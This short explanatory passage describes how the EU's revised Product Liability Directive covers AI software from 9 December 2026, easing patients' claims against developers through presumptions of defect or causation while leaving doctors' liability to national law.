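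The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make claims against developers easier. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely. The directive leaves the doctor's liability to national law, so a court could still find a doctor negligent for following a defective recommendation.
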